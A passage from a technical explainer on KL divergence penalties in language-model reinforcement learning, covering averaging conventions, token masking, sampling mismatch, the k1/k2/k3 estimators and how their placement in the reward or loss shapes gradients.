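| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean per response: (10 + 9)/2 | 9.5 |
| Mean over pooled tokens: 19/1,000 | 0.019 |
| Mean of the per-response means: (0.10 + 0.01)/2 | 0.055 |

A program can log any of these as "KL", and the largest is 500 times the smallest. They can also move in opposite directions. Suppose that at a later checkpoint the second response has 1,900 tokens and a total of 15 nats, while the first is unchanged. The mean per response rises by 32%, to 12.5 nats, while the pooled mean falls by 34%, to 0.0125 nats per token, and the mean of means barely changes.

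GRPO's objective implies the 0.055. It divides the sum over tokens in each response by |o|, the number of tokens in that response, and then averages over the responses in the group. The KL term in *DeepSeek-V3.2* is part of the sum over tokens, so it is averaged in the same way.

Gao and colleagues use the summed figure, 9.5, because they measure the divergence between distributions over whole responses. They also study best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL from the initial policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. This formula does not depend on response length, so its result should be compared only with a trained policy's summed KL. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) also defines the divergence over complete strings.

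Lambert describes Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that divides every response's sum by the same maximum length. With a maximum of 1,000 tokens, the example gives 0.0095. He also calculates that under GRPO's averaging, a token in a 5-token response has twice the weight in the gradient of one in a 10-token response, which can bias the model away from long answers. In the example, a token in the short response has nine times the weight of one in the long response. Pooling the tokens weights them equally, but the long response then supplies 90% of the average. Lambert notes that this may encourage longer answers.

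The averaging rule can also change the meaning of the coefficient. Suppose β is 0.05 and a program subtracts the penalty from the reward. With sums, the two responses lose 0.5 and 0.45. With per-token averages, they lose 0.005 and 0.0005. Restoring the original penalties would require multiplying β by 100 for the first response and by 900 for the second, so no single factor converts one convention into the other. GRPO's 1/|o| divides the reward term as well, so the balance between reward and penalty within a response is the same as with sums, and only the response's weight relative to others changes.

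Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, has a related problem because it scores each response by β times its summed log-ratio, which depends on length. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) compares two remedies. The first averages the log-ratio over tokens, then multiplies by the pair's mean length to return it to the scale of a sum. The second sums over equal numbers of tokens sampled at random from each response. If the 100-token response above is the preferred one, the difference in total log-ratio is 1 nat with plain sums, 45 with the rescaled average, and about 9 with sampling. The paper favours sampling because averaging removes the variation among tokens.

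A summed KL penalty can be applied once at the end of the response or split across its tokens. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes the equivalent token-level view, in which each token receives its own penalty as a reward. Summing token-level divergences in the loss gives a different gradient. Zhang and Ba show that this gradient weights each token only by its own log-ratio, while the gradient of the whole-response KL also includes the log-ratios of all later tokens.

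### Which tokens count

The unit is the easiest choice to correct for. An average of 9.5 nats is 13.7 bits.

The sum should exclude prompt tokens, because the divergence compares distributions over responses to a given prompt. It should also exclude padding, the filler that brings all responses in a batch to equal length. A program may correctly set the log-ratios of padding tokens to zero but still count those tokens in the denominator. If both example responses were padded to 900 tokens, this error would give a pooled mean of 19/1,800, or 0.011, instead of 0.019.

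The case for masking tool output is less obvious, because the output appears in the middle of a response. A model that searches the web writes a query, receives a page of results, and continues writing. The results have the same probability given the query, whichever model wrote the query, so that probability cancels out of π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The results still affect the probabilities of the tokens that follow. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, therefore keeps tool outputs in the history but counts only the tokens that the policy generated. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same rule to the whole loss and recommends building the mask segment by segment during generation, because training on tool output teaches the model to predict text it did not generate. Masked tokens set to zero still lower an average if they are counted in the length. If 600 of the 900 tokens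 in the long response were search results, its 9 nats would come from 300 tokens, and the average would be 0.03 nats per token instead of 0.01.

The end-of-text token belongs in the sum because stopping is one of the policy's choices. Suppose the policy and the reference differ only in their probability of ending the response at each position, which is 0.02 for the policy and 0.01 for the reference. The policy's responses average 50 tokens, including the end-of-text token. Each of the other 49 tokens, on average, has a log-ratio of log(0.98/0.99) = −0.010, and the last has log 2 = 0.693, so the expected sum is 0.196 nats. Without the end-of-text token, it is −0.497, but a KL divergence can't be negative. Lambert advises either including or excluding the token, as long as the code is consistent. Consistency may be enough to compare runs within one codebase, but the sum estimates the sequence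 KL only if it includes the token.

### Truncated responses and the choice of prompts

A response cut off at the length limit has no end-of-text token, and its log-ratio covers only the tokens generated before the cutoff, so a lower limit usually means a lower KL. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a limit of 2,048 tokens, and about 30% of responses reached it. They list three common treatments: leaving these responses out of the loss, counting them as failures, and counting them as failures while also lowering the reward for long responses that finish. If a program that leaves them out of the loss also leaves them out of its KL average, that average covers only finished responses. With 30% of responses cut off at 2,048 tokens, finished responses averaging 1,000 tokens, and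 a KL of 0.01 nats per token, the average would be 10 nats per response instead of 13.1. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation recommends subtracting a fixed amount from the score of responses without an end-of-text token. This doesn't change the KL formula, but it may still affect the KL by changing response length.

Published figures are also averages over prompts, as Amini and colleagues note. A policy trained on mathematics might diverge from the reference model by 20 nats on mathematics problems and 1 nat on ordinary conversation, and the average over an even mixture would be 10.5 nats. Each training batch contains different prompts, so some of the variation in a logged KL curve comes from the prompts alone.

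A fixed set of held-out prompts avoids this. Wang and colleagues track entropy on 64 such prompts, scoring the same stored responses from the initial policy each time. Reverse KL requires new samples from the current policy at each measurement, because the estimate depends on the source of the text. In the earlier example, it was 0.292 with one source and 0.440 with the other.

### Temperature and truncated sampling

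The chain rule requires responses from π_θ itself, but many sampling settings change the distribution. Temperature T raises every token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so a value below 1 favours likely tokens. Top-k sampling discards unlikely tokens, as top-p sampling does, but always keeps exactly k of them. If μ is the distribution that results, and the program scores the tokens under the full models, the average log-ratio is

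E_μ[log(π_θ/π_ref)] = KL(μ‖π_ref) − KL(μ‖π_θ)

This is negative whenever μ is closer to the reference than to the policy. Amini and colleagues point out that even exact sampling can give a negative average by chance. Taking more samples reduces that error, but not the error from a mismatched sampler.

In the example with π_θ = (0.8, 0.2) and π_ref = (0.5, 0.5), the true KL is 0.193. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 gives an average log-ratio of 0.302, and sampling at a temperature of 2 gives 0.008. The usual correction is to apply the temperature when scoring too. Applying T = 0.7 to both models gives 0.324, which is a real KL, but between two sharpened models. OpenAI's 2019 code made this correction. When Hugging Face left it out in an informal test, the KL rose faster than expected and performance deteriorated.

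Truncation is harder to correct. For example, a three-token vocabulary might have π_θ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and π_ref = (0.6, 0.36, 0.04). The policy has moved probability to the third token, which top-k sampling with k = 2 never picks. The other two tokens are each 5/6 as likely under the policy as under the reference, so every sample has a log-ratio of ln(5/6) ≈ −0.182.

| Sampling and scoring | Average log-ratio |
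|---|---|
| Exact sampling, full models | 0.176 |
| Top-2 sampling, full models | −0.182 |
| The same, with importance weights | −0.146 |
| Top-2 sampling, mask applied to π_θ | 0.041 |
| Top-2 sampling, mask applied to both models | 0 |

When the penalty is subtracted from the reward, a negative average increases the reward. Hugging Face warns that exploiting this may be much easier for a policy than learning the actual task. Its FAQ lists a minimum response length as another cause of negative averages, since the sampler then ignores the end-of-text token until the response is long enough. If the policy gives that token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it almost none, each token sampled in its place has a log-ratio of about −0.69.

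Importance weights cannot correct for truncation, because the removed tokens never appear in the sample. Each kept token's weight is the total probability of all kept tokens, which is 0.8 here and usually much closer to 1. The simplest solution is to avoid truncation. *Stale but Stable* (2026) uses a temperature of 1, a top-p of 1 and no top-k, and the Hugging Face FAQ recommends the same top-k and top-p settings.

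### The retained sampling mask

DeepSeek wanted to keep truncated sampling because it stops very unlikely tokens from entering the training data, so *DeepSeek-V3.2* excludes the discarded tokens from π_θ too, using a stored record called the sampling mask. *Stale but Stable* gives the formula for this kind of correction. The trainer sets the score of every excluded token to minus infinity before converting scores to probabilities, so the remaining probabilities add up to 1. If the policy hasn't changed since it generated the batch, the text is scored under exactly the distribution it was sampled from. DeepSeek reports that combining top-p sampling with the mask kept the language of the responses consistent.

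In the three-token example, the mask turns the policy into (0.625, 0.375, 0), and its KL from the full reference is 0.041. Masking the reference too makes the two distributions identical, so the KL is zero. DeepSeek's description mentions the mask only for π_old and π_θ. Neither result can be negative, but the first omits most of the policy's shift towards the third token and the second omits all of it, so a masked KL is not comparable to the 0.176 from exact sampling.

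Wang and colleagues tested an equivalent correction on a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model. After ten steps with truncated sampling, accuracy on held-out problems was 84.2% with the correction and 75.3% without it. They acknowledge that part of the gain may be recovery from earlier damage, because the starting checkpoint came from an uncorrected run. These runs had no KL penalty, so they show that the mismatch harms training even without one. In their survey of software and technical reports, 7 of the 55 entries that disclosed sampling settings left the mismatch uncorrected in training.

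A mask cannot help when the two programs are given different text. *RTPO* (2026) describes agents that generate each turn from a shortened or summarised history, while the trainer scores the same tokens given the full history. The probabilities then differ even with identical weights and exact sampling, and the gap widens in later turns as the omitted history grows.

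## Estimating the divergence from sampled tokens

The sequence KL is a sum over every response the policy could give. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10⁵¹ possible responses of ten tokens, and without a length limit the number is infinite. Amini and colleagues note that efficient exact methods exist for a few very simple language models, such as deterministic finite automata, but see no reason to expect such a method for neural networks.

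Training programs therefore estimate the KL from responses sampled from π_θ, using each token's log-probability under both models. By the chain rule, they can estimate the divergence at each position from the token sampled there and add up the results. A good estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many draws equals the true value, and has low variance, so individual estimates are usually close to it.

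### The derivation of k1, k2 and k3

The formulas in most RLHF code come from a blog post. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, works with the ratio r = π_ref(token)/π_θ(token), for a token drawn from π_θ, and compares three estimators:

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ · (log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

The first, k1, is the log-ratio itself. It is unbiased because the KL is defined as the average log-ratio, but when the two models are close, about half of its draws are negative. k2 is never negative and varies much less between draws, but it is biased.

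To get low variance without bias, Schulman adds a control variate to k1. A control variate is a quantity whose average is known in advance and which tends to be high when the estimator is low. Here it is r − 1, because the average of r is

E[r] = Σ π_θ · (π_ref/π_θ) = Σ π_ref = 1

Because r − 1 averages zero, k1 + λ·(r − 1) is unbiased for any constant λ. When the reference gives a token a higher probability than the policy does, k1 is negative and r − 1 is positive, so the two partly cancel. The best λ depends on both distributions and is hard to calculate. Schulman chose λ = 1, which gives k3, so that the estimate could never be negative (log r is never greater than r − 1). On a graph, k3 is the vertical gap between the logarithm and its tangent at r = 1.

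In the two-token example, π_θ = (0.8, 0.2) and π_ref = (0.5, 0.5), so the true KL is 0.193 nats. The estimators behave as follows.

| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A (r = 0.625) | 0.470 | 0.110 | 0.095 |
| Token B (r = 2.5) | −0.916 | 0.420 | 0.584 |
| Average under π_θ | 0.193 | 0.172 | 0.193 |
| Standard deviation of one draw | 0.555 | 0.124 | 0.195 |

No single draw of k1, k2 or k3 gives the true value of 0.193. The averages of k1 and k3 are exact, and k2's is 11% too low. Amini and colleagues derive the best λ as the sum of KL(π_θ‖π_ref) and KL(π_ref‖π_θ), divided by the variance of r. In this example it is 0.74. With that value both tokens give exactly 0.193, but only because there are two tokens.

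The bias of k2 is small when the models are close. Schulman explains this by writing both the KL and the average of k2 as E[f(r)], with f(r) = −log r for the KL and f(r) = ½(log r)² for k2. Near r = 1, the first-order term of f averages to zero because r has a mean of 1. The main remaining term depends on the second derivative of f at 1, which is 1 for both functions, so both averages approximate the same squared distance. If the policy has moved to (0.55, 0.45), k2 is 0.25% too low on average.

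The most accurate estimator also depends on the number of draws, because averaging reduces variance but not bias. In the two-token example, k2 has the smallest mean squared error up to about 55 draws. Beyond that, k3 has a smaller error than k2, and beyond about 700 draws k1 does too. Tang and Munos found the same pattern in a simulation with small probability tables, where k2 was more accurate than k1 at small sample sizes but then stopped improving because of its bias.

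### Schulman's tests and their range

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, using ten million draws. The true KL is 0.005 when the means are 0.1 apart and 0.5 when they are 1 apart. The table gives the bias and standard deviation as multiples of the true value.

| | Bias, KL = 0.005 | Std. dev., KL = 0.005 | Bias, KL = 0.5 | Std. dev., KL = 0.5 |
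|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

At a KL of 0.005, k1 needs about 40,000 draws to bring the standard error down to 10% of the true value, while k3 needs only about 200. At a KL of 0.5, k1 needs 400 and k3 needs 290, so most of k3's advantage disappears. At this larger KL, k2 overestimates the divergence by 25%, but it underestimates it in the two-token example, so no fixed correction will remove the bias.

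Schulman concluded that k3 appears to be strictly better than k2, but the tests stop at a true KL of 0.5 nats. Many people have nevertheless taken the conclusion as a general recommendation for k3. For the normal distributions in those tests, if the true KL is K, the variance of k1 is 2K and the variance of k3 is exp(2K) − 1 − 2K. The two are equal at about 0.63 nats, and k3 has the higher variance beyond that point. At 5 nats, the standard deviation is 0.63 times the true value for k1 and about 30 times the true value for k3.

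### When k3's variance grows without bound

The trouble comes from r, which becomes enormous when the policy has nearly abandoned something that the reference still likes. The variance of r is

Var(r) = Σ π_ref²/π_θ − 1

If the policy's probability for one token approaches zero while the reference's stays fixed, that token's term grows without limit. The variance formulas of Amini and colleagues imply that k3 has lower variance than k1 only if Var(r) is less than twice the sum of the KLs in the two directions.

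Suppose π_ref is (0.5, 0.5) over tokens A and B, and π_θ has reached (0.999, 0.001). The true KL is 0.685. The k3 estimate is 0.193 for token A and 493 for token B, so its average reaches the true KL only through a token drawn about once in 1,000 samples. Over a batch of a few hundred tokens, the average k3 will usually be less than a third of the true divergence. The standard deviation per token is 15.6 for k3 and only 0.22 for k1.

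The variance of k3 can be infinite when it is calculated on whole responses. In the previous section's example, where the policy and the reference differ only in their probability of stopping at each position (0.02 and 0.01), the sequence KL is 0.196 nats. But the terms of Var(r), where r is the ratio for the whole response, grow by a factor of 0.99²/0.98 ≈ 1.0001 with each additional token, so their sum diverges. If k3 is instead calculated at each token and summed, nearly every response gives a total between 0.193 and 0.21, close to the true value.

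In the main experiment against k3, Amini and colleagues took a GPT-2 model trained on film reviews as the reference and fine-tuned a copy of it to write positive reviews. They drew 4,000 responses from the copy for each of 512 short prompts. With one response per prompt, k1 estimated the divergence at 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. k3 did worst on neutral and negative prompts, where the fine-tuned model occasionally wrote a negative review to which the reference assigned a far higher probability. They attribute k3's low average to numerical instability in computing r, though missing a few rare samples with huge k3 values would also lower it. Using the best λ, estimated from 1,000 samples, gave the same result as k1.

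The team applied the formula to the probability ratio of whole responses. Shah and colleagues describe the more common practice of summing token-level estimates, where k3 is much safer. It is then least reliable on individual tokens that the policy has almost stopped producing, as in the example with 0.999.

k3 is unbiased only if the policy gives some probability to every response the reference might produce, because otherwise the average of r is less than 1. If the policy gives zero probability to responses that have a total probability of 0.1 under the reference, r averages 0.9 and k3 is on average 0.1 nats too low. A language model's usual softmax output never gives a probability of exactly zero, but truncated sampling does.

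### Using the full next-token distribution

All three estimators use only the probabilities of the token that the policy happened to choose. But a language model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each step. The sum over all responses is out of reach, while the sum over the next token has only as many terms as the vocabulary. Amini and colleagues therefore sample responses as usual, then calculate the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at each position:

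Σ_t Σ_v π_θ(v|x, y_<t) · log [π_θ(v|x, y_<t)/π_ref(v|x, y_<t)]

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Replacing a random quantity with its average, given what came before, is called Rao-Blackwellisation. It leaves the expected value unchanged and can't increase the variance. The estimate is also never negative, because each position contributes an exact KL divergence.

The only remaining randomness is in which earlier tokens are sampled. In the previous section's example with two-token responses, the policy diverges from the reference at the second token only after a B, so the estimate is 0.193 for responses that start with A and 0.687 for those that start with B. Its mean is 0.292, the correct value, and its standard deviation is 0.20. k1 has a standard deviation of 0.46 and equals −3.2 for a response of two Bs.

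In the film-review experiment, the Rao-Blackwellised estimator gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.16 for k1. This reduction is about what doubling the number of responses would achieve, but it is much smaller than Schulman's factor of 14 for k3 at small distances. The Rao-Blackwellised estimator also gave more consistent RLHF training runs than k1.

They write that the estimator was missing from the literature and from open-source RLHF libraries, but it had been used as a measurement at least once before. The appendix of *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) describes the same calculation, with one response for each of 256 prompts, or 32 prompts for a larger model to save computing time.

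Summing over the whole vocabulary mainly requires more memory. Amini and colleagues show that the extra arithmetic doesn't change the order of the running time, because generating a token already involves scoring the whole vocabulary. *OPRD* (2026) compares these options for distillation, where a teacher model replaces the reference, and reports that memory grows from B·T for B responses of T tokens to B·T·|V|, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. For one response of 10,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, this is 1.5 billion numbers per model, or 6 gigabytes at four bytes each, compared with 40 kilobytes for the sampled tokens alone. Differentiating the sum also requires a backward pass through all those entries, which *KL for a KL* (2026) describes as a substantial overhead.

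A better implementation can avoid most of the storage. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) describes a routine that processes the vocabulary in blocks, adding each block to running totals and then discarding its scores. This still gives the exact sum, so the memory use comes from the simple implementation, not the estimator.

### Keeping only the most likely tokens

Another way to save memory is to use only the k most likely tokens at each position, where k is a count unrelated to the names k1, k2 and k3. A few tokens usually have most of the probability, and *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) found that 16 were enough to retain most of it, using 144 MiB per batch. Memory use grows in proportion to k, but the probability covered soon levels off.

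The remaining tokens, called the tail, may have little probability but still contribute much of the divergence. Papers treat the tail differently, and the choice can greatly change the computed divergence. An example is a four-token vocabulary with π_θ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05) and π_ref = (0.6, 0.36, 0.01, 0.03), where only the top two tokens are kept.

| Treatment of the tail | Result in nats |
|---|---|
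| Full sum, for comparison | 0.286 |
| Drop the tail | −0.146 |
| Drop it and rescale both distributions to add up to 1 | 0 |
| Merge it into a single token | 0.176 |
| Sample one tail token | 0.396 or −0.044, averaging 0.286 |

*OPRD* describes the version with rescaling, which misses any probability that moves between the top tokens and the tail. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) merges the tail, which adds almost no memory. The merged version tracks the tail's total probability but misses changes within the tail, so it can underestimate the KL but never overestimate it. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) proves this and shows that the error equals the policy's tail probability times the KL between the two tails, each rescaled to sum to 1. In this example, the formula gives 0.2 × 0.549 = 0.110, which is exactly the missing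 amount.

Zhang and Ba's estimator calculates the top-k part exactly, draws one extra token from the tail, and multiplies that token's log-ratio by the tail's total probability. It is unbiased for any k and uses memory in proportion to k. With k = 0 it reduces to k1, and with k equal to the whole vocabulary it is the full sum. A program could reuse the token from the response instead of drawing an extra one, but that token is rarely in the tail. In the example, reusing it would give an estimate of −0.146 four times out of five and 2.56 in most of the other cases.

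With a large k, the tail may not be worth including during training. Zhang and Ba found that models trained with k = 32 did about as well without it. In a published KL figure, however, dropping the tail still introduces a bias of unknown size and may make the figure negative.

### The source of the tokens

Every derivation above assumes that the tokens came from π_θ. If they came from π_old = (0.5, 0.5) instead, k1 averages −0.223 in the two-token example, as an earlier section showed. A KL divergence can't be negative, so this value reveals the mistake. On the same tokens, k3 averages 0.339, which is a plausible KL but equals neither KL(π_θ‖π_ref) = 0.193 nor KL(π_ref‖π_θ) = 0.223. Because k3 is never negative, its sign can't reveal the mistake. The documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate* warns that on tokens from another source, the result is still non-negative but no longer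 estimates either divergence.

Importance weights correct the token-level estimate. The weights π_θ/π_old are 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and the weighted average of k3 is 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.095 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.584 = 0.193. Zhang and Ba point out that the full sum over the vocabulary needs no such weight, because it never uses the sampled token. This is true at a given position, but the earlier tokens still came from π_old, so the average over positions weights contexts by their probability under π_old instead of π_θ. For the sequence KL, Amini and colleagues therefore multiply even the Rao-Blackwellised estimate by the importance weight of the whole response.

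That weight is the product of the weights of all the tokens, so it varies widely in long responses. If the logarithms of the token weights are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.05, the weight of a 1,000-token response typically varies by a factor of about 5 in either direction. Shah and colleagues note that in practice programs use token-level weights or, as in GRPO, leave them out of the KL term. A KL logged from off-policy tokens is then approximate, and the error grows with the gap between π_θ and π_old.

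Tokens from π_θ can also be used to estimate the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π_θ). Schulman's formula for this is r·log r − (r − 1), which is also never negative. It gives 0.081 for A and 0.791 for B, and its average is the correct value, 0.223. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) derives the same two estimators and explains the extra factor of r as an importance weight, needed because the forward KL averages over the reference's tokens while the samples come from π_θ.

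### Formulas with the ratio upside down

In all of these formulas, the distribution that produced the tokens belongs in the denominator of r. This is easy to get wrong, perhaps because Schulman samples from q and writes r = p/q, while many other texts sample from p. Swapping the two models flips the sign of log r, which leaves k2 unchanged because it squares log r, but makes k1 and k3 incorrect.

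*SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which trains a model on questions the model writes itself, lists the three estimators in an appendix. As of January 2026, that appendix had π_θ/π_ref in k1 and k3 where π_ref/π_θ belongs. The December 2025 version of *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* mistakenly inverts the ratio in only the first term of k3, giving π_θ/π_ref − 1 + log(π_θ/π_ref). The table applies these formulas to the two-token example, with tokens sampled from π_θ.

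| Formula | Token A | Token B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 |
| k1 in *SeRL* | −0.470 | 0.916 | −0.193 |
| k3 in *SeRL* | 0.130 | 0.316 | 0.167 |
| k3 in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs* | 1.070 | −1.516 | 0.553 |

An inverted k1 has the wrong sign, so subtracting it from the reward would encourage the policy to move away from the reference. The inverted k3 is harder to spot because it is never negative and is only 13% too low here. But when π_θ is (0.999, 0.001), it averages 0.311, while the true value is 0.685. Yao and colleagues show that this form is an unbiased estimator of KL(π_ref‖π_θ) if the tokens come from π_ref. The third formula is biased and not always positive.

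A misprint in a paper doesn't mean the code has the same error. Fang and colleagues trained with an existing library, OpenRLHF, so their error may well appear only in the appendix. The misprint in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs* matters more, because the paper attributes spikes in training to k3's exponential term. If its code matched its printed formula, those runs tested something other than k3. Careful papers contain similar errors. Tang and Munos give k3 correctly but then name −π/π_ref + 1 as the term that averages zero, and *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* inverts the log-ratio in its definition of the KL but then describes a correct calculation.

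The average of r over the sampled tokens should be close to 1, and checking this can catch both an inverted ratio and tokens from the wrong source. In the two-token example, the average is exactly 1 when the ratio and source are both correct, 1.36 when the ratio is inverted, and 1.56 when the tokens come from (0.5, 0.5). The check becomes unreliable when the models' distributions differ greatly, because rare tokens with a very large r then dominate the average.

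## Penalty in the reward or in the loss: which gradient results

Training changes a model's weights by following a gradient, so a KL estimate affects the model only through the gradient it produces. An estimator with the correct average can still produce the wrong gradient. The gradient depends on whether the program puts the estimate in the reward or in the loss.

PPO-style RLHF, as in InstructGPT, puts the KL penalty in the reward. It multiplies each sampled token's log-ratio by β and subtracts the result from the reward as a constant. A high log-ratio therefore affects the update in the same way as a low reward. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss. It computes the k3 estimate from the same log-probabilities, adds β·k3 to the loss as a separate term, and differentiates that term with respect to the weights.

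### The two parts of the gradient

Let k(y) be any of the estimators, evaluated on a response y from the policy. Its average is Σ π_θ(y)·k(y). The weights θ affect this sum in two ways, because they change both how often the policy produces y and the value of k on y. The product rule gives a term for each:

∇ Σ π_θ(y)·k(y) = Σ ∇π_θ(y)·k(y) + Σ π_θ(y)·∇k(y)

Since ∇π_θ = π_θ·∇log π_θ, both terms are averages over responses from the policy:

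∇E[k] = E[k·∇log π_θ] + E[∇k]

We call E[k·∇log π_θ] the sampling part and E[∇k] the estimate part. Zhang and colleagues prove this formula for general functions, and Tang and Munos apply it to KL estimators. If k is unbiased for every policy, as k1 and k3 are, then E[k] equals the true KL, so the two parts must add up to the true KL's gradient.

Each placement keeps only one part of the gradient. In the reward, k is treated as a constant, so ∇k never appears, and the policy-gradient update multiplies k by ∇log π_θ, which gives the sampling part. In the loss, automatic differentiation computes ∇k on the sampled tokens, which gives the estimate part. The sampling part is missing there because, as Shah and colleagues note, automatic differentiation cannot differentiate through the random draw of a token.

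With k1, one part happens to be enough. The reference model is fixed, so the derivative of log(π_θ/π_ref) is just ∇log π_θ, and its average is zero:

E[∇log π_θ] = Σ π_θ·∇log π_θ = Σ ∇π_θ = ∇1 = 0

The estimate part of k1 therefore vanishes, and the sampling part is the whole gradient:

∇KL(π_θ‖π_ref) = E[log(π_θ/π_ref)·∇log π_θ]

PPO-style RLHF subtracts the log-ratio, k1, from the reward, and the resulting policy-gradient update penalizes KL divergence from the reference model. If a program differentiates k1 in the loss instead, the penalty's gradient averages to zero over samples from the current policy.

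### Every placement in the two-token example

Suppose the two-token policy has a single adjustable weight, the logit s = log[π_θ(A)/π_θ(B)]. At π_θ = (0.8, 0.2), s is log 4 ≈ 1.386. Raising s slightly changes log π_θ(A) at a rate of 0.2 and log π_θ(B) at a rate of −0.8. With π_ref = (0.5, 0.5), the true gradient of the reverse KL is

0.8 × 0.470 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.916) × (−0.8) = 0.075 + 0.147 = 0.222

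Training moves against the gradient of a penalty, so a positive number means the penalty lowers s and brings the policy back towards the reference.

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.222 |
| k2 | −0.049 | 0.222 | 0.172 |
| k3 | −0.078 | 0.300 | 0.222 |

For k1 in the loss, a single draw gives a gradient of 0.2 for token A or −0.8 for token B, regardless of the reference model. These gradients cancel on average, so the term only adds noise to the update.

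The derivative of k2 = ½(log r)² is the log-ratio times ∇log π_θ, the same term k1 contributes to the gradient when it is in the reward. So k2 in the loss gives the correct gradient, even though its average is 11% below the true KL divergence in this example. Using k2 in both the reward and the loss gives 0.172, which is the gradient of k2's biased average rather than of the KL divergence.

The derivative of k3 is (1 − r)·∇log π_θ. This gives 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−1.5) × (−0.8) = 0.300, the gradient of the forward KL. The 1 averages out, and in the remaining term the sampling probabilities cancel:

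−E[r·∇log π_θ] = −Σ π_θ·(π_ref/π_θ)·∇log π_θ = −Σ π_ref·∇log π_θ = ∇KL(π_ref‖π_θ)

This restraint comes entirely from the control variate, r − 1, which Schulman added only to reduce noise. Tang and Munos show this with the general form k1 + λ·(r − 1). Its average is the reverse KL for any λ, but its gradient in the loss is λ times the gradient of the forward KL. At λ = 0 the penalty has no effect, and at λ = 1 it is k3. In the two-token example, the λ with the lowest variance was 0.74, and 0.74 × 0.300 = 0.222, the true gradient. The two match because at that λ the estimate is 0.193 for both tokens, so using it as a reward favours neither token and the sampling part of the gradient is zero. With a larger vocabulary, generally no single λ makes the estimate equal for all tokens.

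With k3 in the reward, the gradient in this example has the wrong sign. The program deducts 0.584 for token B and 0.095 for token A, so the update makes B less likely, even though the policy already produces B less often than the reference does. If A also has the higher reward, the reward and the penalty both push the policy towards A, and raising β strengthens that push. With π_ref = (0.9, 0.1) and the same policy, k3 in the reward gives a gradient with the right sign but less than a quarter of the correct size (−0.030 instead of −0.130).

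Shah and colleagues point out that using the same estimator in both the reward and the loss recovers the correct gradient. For k3, the two contributions sum to 0.300 − 0.078 = 0.222. They also tested k1 and k3, but not k2, in the reward alone and in the loss alone, on a small model of binary sequences in which the chance of a 1 depends on the number of 1s so far. The exact gradient has a formula in this model, so they could measure the error directly, using 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each. Only k1 in the reward had a low bias, and k3 in the reward had the highest.

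### The weight each token receives

The placements can also be compared by the number that multiplies ∇log π_θ for each sampled token. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, call this number the gradient coefficient and use it to translate any loss into an equivalent reward. The correct coefficient is the log-ratio, which results from using k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss. Using k3 in the loss gives 1 − r, the first-order approximation of the log-ratio near r = 1.

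| π_θ/π_ref for the token | Log-ratio | 1 − r |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 1.6 | 0.470 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.916 | −1.5 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −99 |

The gradient coefficient of k3 never exceeds 1, however much more likely a token has become, but it is unbounded for tokens whose probability the policy has reduced to nearly zero. Liu and colleagues therefore describe k3 in the loss as both weaker than the true penalty and liable to cause explosive updates.

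Both descriptions fit a policy that has reached (0.999, 0.001). The true gradient is 0.007, while k3 in the loss averages 0.499, about 70 times as much. Almost all of that average comes from token B, which appears about once in 1,000 samples. In a batch without B, k3 in the loss gives 0.0005 and k1 in the reward gives 0.0007. Most updates with k3 in the loss are therefore slightly too weak, and the rare ones that include B are far too strong. The difference nearly disappears close to the reference. At (0.55, 0.45), the true gradient is 0.0497 and k3 in the loss averages 0.0500.

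k3 has low variance as an estimate of the KL, but its gradient does not. At (0.8, 0.2), one draw of the gradient has a standard deviation of 0.45 with k3 in the loss and 0.26 with k1 in the reward. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of 1 − r is the chi-squared divergence, which also makes k3 an unreliable estimate of the KL when the models are far apart.

Looking at coefficients also makes it easier to consider penalties that are not KL divergences. One such penalty, derived from the squared difference between the two models' probabilities, has the coefficient π_θ − π_ref, which always lies between −1 and 1. In the two-token example, its gradient is 0.096. Such bounded penalties have been suggested for cases where stability matters most.

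### A different optimum

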